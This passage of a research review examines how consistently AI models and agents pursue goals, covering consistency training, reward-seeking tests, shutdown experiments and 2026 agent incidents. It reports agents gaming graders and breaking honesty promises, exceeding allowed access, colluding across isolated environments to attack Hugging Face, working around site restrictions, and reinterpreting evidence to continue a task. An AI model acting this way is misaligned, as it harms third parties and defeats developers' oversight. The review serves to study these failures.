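Another approach is to train a model on choices that are already consistent. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on the purchases of 50,000 simulated shoppers. For each purchase, a program drew a random bundle that used up the budget and kept it only if the shopper's whole record still satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. By Afriat's theorem, each such record fits some utility function, so the program did not need to specify one.

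Aguiar and Kashaev then gave the model 35 real choices by each of 154 people in an experiment with three goods, and had it predict what they would choose next. Fine-tuning cut the error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next five, ten or fifteen. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied the axiom, so data from perfectly consistent agents helped the model predict the choices of people who weren't consistent.

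This doesn't show that the axiom was responsible. A shopper who spends a random share of the budget on each good also tends to buy less of whatever is expensive, and the original model's predictions may not have reflected even that pattern. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't fine-tune a version on random shoppers who kept to their budgets but broke the axiom, which would have separated the two explanations. They also scored the model on how well it predicted people's choices, and didn't report whether its own predictions obeyed the axiom.

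### Andrews's penalties

Andrews proposes training on the axioms directly. A program would generate bets or budgets, ask a model to respond, measure how badly the responses contradict one another, and penalise the model by that amount. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, so the program could generate any number of problems. It could also word the same problem in several ways and penalise the model for changing its answer when only the wording changed. A second model could search for problems that the first one answers inconsistently.

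Theorems of the form "if and only if" suit this purpose because a developer can use them to tell when the checking is complete. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a model gives them 50%, 40% and 30% chances of winning and 50%, 60% and 70% chances of losing. A developer who checked only that each event and its opposite add up to 100% would find nothing wrong, but a trader could sell the model three bets for a total of $1.20, each paying $1 if a different candidate wins, and pay out only $1. De Finetti's theorem shows that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss, so a developer who has ruled out all such bets needs no further test of coherence on those answers.

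Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its own answers, but correcting it on one consistency check didn't reliably make it more consistent on the others.

Training improves a network in small steps, so it also needs a penalty that shrinks gradually. For probabilities, Andrews uses the largest sure loss per dollar staked, and for purchases, one minus Afriat's efficiency index. For Echenique and Saito's joint test of beliefs and utilities, Andrews defines a new measure. For example, one agent bought payouts of $120 for rain and $70 for dry weather when rain was the more expensive bet, then $7 for rain and $12 for dry weather when dry weather was more expensive. The contradiction depends on $120 being more than $70 and $12 being more than $7. It disappears if the larger payout in each pair shrinks to 7/12 of its value, so the penalty is 5/12, or about 0.42. If the agent had bought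 $100 for both kinds of weather the first time, there would be no penalty.

This is still a proposal, and the August 2026 version has proofs but no trained model. Aguiar and Kashaev worry that such a penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and that Afriat's index is an unreliable target because people's scores depend a lot on how an experiment is designed. They also point out that someone has to decide how heavily to weight the penalty. Training might also just teach a model to split every budget evenly, which is enough for a perfect score.

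Even a penalty that worked perfectly would not show whether a model's goal was good. A financial assistant that always recommended whatever paid its owner the highest commission could satisfy every axiom, while one that tried to help its customers but weighed risk slightly differently each time would be penalised.

### Coherence as a by-product

Training for accuracy might produce coherence without a penalty for incoherence, since the true probabilities never contradict one another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On the news questions, the model gave an answer and its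 confidence q in that answer. A right answer scored 2 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scored −q².

This rule rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 1.19 on average if it states 70% confidence, and 1.15 if it states 90%. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better on the confidence part by always stating zero.

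They then applied Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, which the training hadn't targeted. The average violation, measured by the profit a trader could guarantee, fell by 15%. (Their main text gives 44%, but this doesn't match their detailed results.) Violations on individual checks changed much more, with some rising and others falling.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
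|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" falls within the limits set by P and Q | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The model got worse at the simplest rule. This isn't very surprising, because the reward scored each question separately and didn't connect an event with its opposite. By a second measure, which partly allows for random error, the overall improvement was only 4%. Accuracy training therefore seems to improve coherence, but weakly and unevenly. The experiment also can't show whether inconsistencies shrink faster where they are more harmful, as Grace's argument implies, because Chandak and colleagues didn't vary how harmful they were.

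Training on human ratings builds in some consistency. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a developer fits a "reward model" that gives every answer a single score. These scores can't form a cycle even if the raters' preferences do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method assumes more than Afriat's axiom does. But a model trained on consistent scores may still choose inconsistently. The survey found no study that had run Afriat's kind of test on models trained by newer methods that relax the assumption.

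### Which goal does training favour?

If training does make a model pursue a goal consistently, it could be the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, these two models behave identically, so no test of their consistency could tell them apart.

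In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate it. If the model follows the grader, the copies should behave differently, each leaning toward what its documents say the grader rewards.

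Telling the model in the prompt what the grader likes would be easier, but capable models often notice that this is a test. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader doesn't work well either, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too and adopt the style to please them. If the model is taught that users and the grader have conflicting preferences, pleasing users can't explain why it adopts the style the grader likes.

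Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

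| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots also tended to side more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Behavior in conflicts between the other parties changed little, so the later snapshots hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was also far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, shifting by an average of 86 percentage points instead of 33.

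The late snapshot is behaving coherently here. A consistent reward maximiser would keep a promise when honesty is rewarded and break it when task completion is rewarded, so a penalty for incoherence would not change this behaviour. Pursuing reward more consistently would make the behaviour worse.

The result covers only coding tasks and snapshots that never had safety training, so it is weak evidence of how the released o3 behaves. As a side effect, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer in the early snapshot, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favours one party, although the checks on models with known goals make this less of a worry.

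Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models seek reward more, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many environments. If they are right, more varied training could strengthen this tendency. For example, if a model makes 1,000 successful attempts in one environment, training can reinforce a trick specific to that environment 1,000 times. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, training reinforces each local trick only ten times, but all 1,000 attempts can still reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Developers usually add variety so that models generalise well, but it could also help the wrong goal generalise.

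### Training in a preferential gap

A developer might sometimes want a model to break an axiom, as in Thornley's plan to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to give very simple agents a preferential gap between early and late shutdown. The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay their shutdown.

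An agent rewarded only for coins learns to press the button whenever there are more coins to collect afterwards. Thornley and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. They divided the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected before shutting down at that time, so that one coin out of one earned the same reward as four out of four. They also had each agent play the same grid repeatedly, and reduced the reward for shutdown times it had already chosen often. The agents learned to choose between early and late shutdown roughly at random, and to collect coins efficiently either way.

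Random choice between shutdown times could reflect either indifference or a preferential gap. If someone added a coin to the later part of the grid, an indifferent agent would start pressing the button. Under this reward, an extra coin makes neither shutdown time more attractive, which is also true for an agent with a preferential gap.

These grid experiments are much simpler than the situation of an AI system that could actually resist shutdown. The agents chose between shutdown times that were certain, while a real system would mostly face actions that make shutdown a little more or less likely. An agent with no preference between two shutdown times might still work to change their probabilities, unless it also follows some rule about gambles. Philosophers disagree about how agents with preference gaps should choose between gambles. An agent might also defend whichever plan it happens to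 pick, as discussed earlier.

Højmark and colleagues' results suggest a further problem. A capable model might choose evenly between shutdown times only because it believes the grader rewards that, and stop once it believes otherwise. To test for this with their method, researchers could train a model to be neutral about when it is shut down, then teach one copy that graders reward neutrality and another that graders reward staying on. If the model really has no preference between shutdown times, both copies should keep choosing as before.

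## What agents do in long tasks and in real use

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a short list of options or a question to answer. Developers also run language models as agents, which choose an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, read the result, and choose again, sometimes for days. Nobody lists the options in advance, so researchers can't easily check these choices for cycles. They can instead compare the outcome with a known right answer, or with how well the model does each part of the job separately.

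### Consistent and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein's proposal, that the failures of more intelligent systems will look like industrial accidents, rested on a survey of people's impressions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study he co-wrote, tested it on language models. They had each model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

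Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the earlier example of a shop that needs 100 boxes, the system that orders 118, 120 and 122 has an error-incoherence below 1%, and the one that orders 80, 100 and 120 has an error-incoherence of 100%. Error-incoherence is different from violating the axioms, because a model with the same circular preferences on every run would break transitivity without any variance.

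Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about AI risk. The models usually attempted each question or bug at least 30 times. For the bugs, the researchers recorded which of the software's automatic tests each repair passed, so they could distinguish bias (failing the same test every time) from variance (failing a different test each time).

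In every setting, a larger share of the models' error was random on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Answers from the longer attempts varied much more but were about as accurate. Length itself may not be the cause, because an unsure model may both write more and answer less consistently. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the random share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

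Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of their error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when a model's answers scatter less. For example, if bias² falls from 80 to 20 and variance falls from 20 to 15, the random share rises from 20% to 43%.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network continue from its own earlier steps. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. But the networks were trained only to copy the optimiser's steps. Rewarding them for reaching the lowest point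 might have taught them to correct their own mistakes.

Random errors are easier to remove when a task allows several attempts, because the answers can be averaged. Averaging 32 answers cuts variance to about a thirty-second of its original value, so if 60% of the error comes from variance, the total error falls by about 58%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way while bias stays the same. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

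Consistent errors don't always indicate a wrong goal, either. A model that has learned a false date will give it every time without pursuing any goal. The tasks Hägele and colleagues used had clear right answers, so they expected little gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where there is such a gap, they worry that consistent error will dominate as models improve.

### Using less than full ability

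An agent can also fail because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

In one task, the agent must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the agent can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues had it work out the height of a single block, then simulated an agent that chose its blocks with errors of the same size. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model has gained 1.5 cm over random out of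 a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of their abilities on some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using them fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Three of its readings were within 0.7 cm of one another, which is less than the typical error of about 1 cm for a single reading at that height.

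The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time, in one continuous conversation, than when the models had to manage the whole task. Losing track of a long conversation therefore doesn't fully explain their weaker performance on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

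An agent can stop early without breaking any rule of rational choice. Under Good's type II rationality, it should stop measuring once another reading isn't worth the effort. The prompt set no penalty for measuring, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught models to finish quickly. If a model's goals included speed as well as tall towers, it could reasonably stop after one reading. The score therefore measures only commitment to the goal in the prompt, which may not be the model's only goal. Still, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to reflect something stable about each of them.

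These results are dated, and Everitt and colleagues left out models with a reasoning mode, which often invented the results of their own actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult. But irrelevant features that resembled goals still affected its behaviour.

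### Shopping for someone else

Real tasks often have no right answer to compare an agent's choice with. A purchase, for example, can't be marked wrong unless the researcher knows what the customer wanted. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) avoids this problem by using a mock online shop in which researchers can change one feature at random. If an agent buys a kettle in 30% of trials when the kettle is in the top row and in 15% when it is in the bottom row, and nothing else differs on average, the position must have caused the difference.

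A product's position and labels both changed what the agents bought. If the customer cares only about the kettle, no ranking of kettles can explain why an agent prefers one kettle when it is in the top row and another when the rows change. This error is consistent, so it would count as bias in Hägele and colleagues' terms, but the agent isn't pursuing the top row as a goal. It could even be following a sensible rule, since real shops often put popular products first. A separate test would be needed to show whether customers end up worse off.

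As Bales pointed out, being exploitable harms an agent only if someone exploits it, but online shops have the motive and the means to do so. A shop would only need to move its most profitable kettle to the top row to exploit an agent, without using a money pump.

The agent also has to decide whether to buy at all. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) places its possible actions on a scale, from recommending a product to adding it to the cart to paying for it. In one version of the test, the prompt states that the user has delegated the purchase and that a recommendation alone leaves the task unfinished. In one safeguard, a cheaper model checks whether the product information settles the shopper's stated concern, and the agent must ask for confirmation if it doesn't.

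To decide whether to buy a product or ask first, an agent needs to know how much a wrong purchase would hurt the customer and how much they mind being asked, as well as which product they prefer. Suppose the right jacket is worth $20 to a customer after paying for it, the wrong one leaves them $60 worse off, and answering a question takes time they value at $2. If the agent is 90% sure that it has found the right jacket, buying it without asking is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = $12 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2 = $16, provided the customer can tell whether the jacket is right. With these values, the agent should ask unless it is at least about 97% sure.

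### Bargaining for someone else

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra ran an experimental market where people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. According to Imas, the agents' deals varied at least as much as the people's did, even though the agents used the same model.

*Agentic Interactions* paired each agent with different opponents, which let the researchers separate the effect of the agent's instructions from luck in whom it met. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The writer's gender and personality also helped predict the outcome, although the agents had no access to either, and the pattern was sometimes the opposite of the one between people. Some people were better at getting an agent to pursue what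 they wanted, a skill the researchers call "machine fluency".

For example, two people might each want at least $80 for a bicycle. One writes "get the highest price you can, but never go below $80", and the other writes "agree on a fair price quickly". The same model could sell one bicycle for $110 and the other for $85. The difference would show that an observer has to read the prompt to work out what the model will do. It wouldn't show that the model was inconsistent, because both agents might be following their instructions perfectly.

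Bargaining skill also matters, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that it varies widely among AI agents. The agents in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, were better than people at a group bargaining game. A very skilled agent with badly written instructions could do worse for its owner than a mediocre agent with good ones, because it would be more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

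### Incidents

Everitt and colleagues' models tended to stop too soon, but some agents in 2026 have had the opposite problem. In July, OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, in environments meant to keep them apart. Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the run in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

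Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in how the grading program worked or in getting access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and because the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

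The attack makes sense only given the agents' false belief that the grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that did this, and the agents had already worked out which answers to submit, so they could have got full marks by submitting them. An observer who knew the agents' options but not their beliefs would misinterpret their choices.

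In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site and reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

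### What incidents can establish

An incident shows that a system can behave in a certain way, but not how often it does. People investigate incidents because something went wrong, and they pay much less attention to runs in which an agent met the same obstacle and stopped. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that exchanged messages were at most about 6% of them. Most of the others may never have found the messages, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused to join. Of the 533 agents that were active where the messages were exchanged while the attack was growing, over 90% took part.

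Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that test is probably between 11% and 35%. This rate applies to one model on one kind of task, with its cyber safeguards turned off.

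Researchers can also restart an agent partway through an incident and change what it sees, which creates the comparison group that the incident lacks. In September, Anthropic did this for incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Hints that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

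Another model in Anthropic's investigation broke off its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck rather than a sign of a firm preference against real harm.

Anthropic also found signs that the task had distorted Mythos 5's beliefs. During the incident, the model kept stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, they were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Context could reasonably explain part of this difference, since the original copy's prompt included a statement that it had no internet access. But if the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, it was violating the separation between beliefs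 and values that Savage's theory requires.

### Comparing the record with the predictions

Omohundro predicted that agents with almost any goal would gather resources, and the Hugging Face attack partly fits this prediction. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details for general use. But these agents wanted the resources for a test they were already taking. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it assessed in September. It has separately collected cases of models acting against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model.

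Omohundro's prediction that agents will resist being shut down fits the attack less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or ruin their tasks, because the results would help other agents. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Another agent considered a risky extra step shortly before submitting its work. It decided against the step after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of over 20%.

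A single utility function could explain both kinds of decision. Suppose every agent valued passing its own test at 1 and giving the others useful information at 0.1, and that volunteering would reduce its chance of passing by a fifth. An agent with a 90% chance would refuse, because it would lose 0.18 to gain 0.1. An agent with a 1% chance would volunteer, because it would lose only 0.002. But the volunteers might instead have been giving in to pressure from agents assigned to recruit them, or following a habit of cooperation from training. The record fits all three explanations because nobody varied the agents' chances of passing while keeping everything else the same.

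Sohl-Dickstein's picture of undirected accidents doesn't fit the attack very well either. Hundreds of agents divided up the work and pursued the same aim for more than a day, consistently departing from what OpenAI wanted. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results, since they expected consistent errors where the score rewards something other than what developers intend. An agent facing an impossible task can pass only by cheating, so here the score and the developers' intent were completely opposed.

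The agents didn't only try to maximise their score, though. One agent found the login details and the flaw that started the attack on Hugging Face's servers. When another agent proposed sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to a dataset, the first agent vetoed it as social engineering, although asking permission was arguably the most innocent step anyone had suggested. A utility function that fit both choices would need some odd values, which would be hard to guess from the agent's other choices.

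Testing whether a model has one stable utility function would require fitting the function to the model's behavior in some long tasks and using it to predict behavior in others. The tasks would have to separate aims that usually go together, such as pleasing the user, getting a high score and helping other agents. Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader wants, and their method could help separate the first two aims. The fitted function may still predict poorly, since the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to forced choices often failed to predict a model's answers even to simple open-ended questions.
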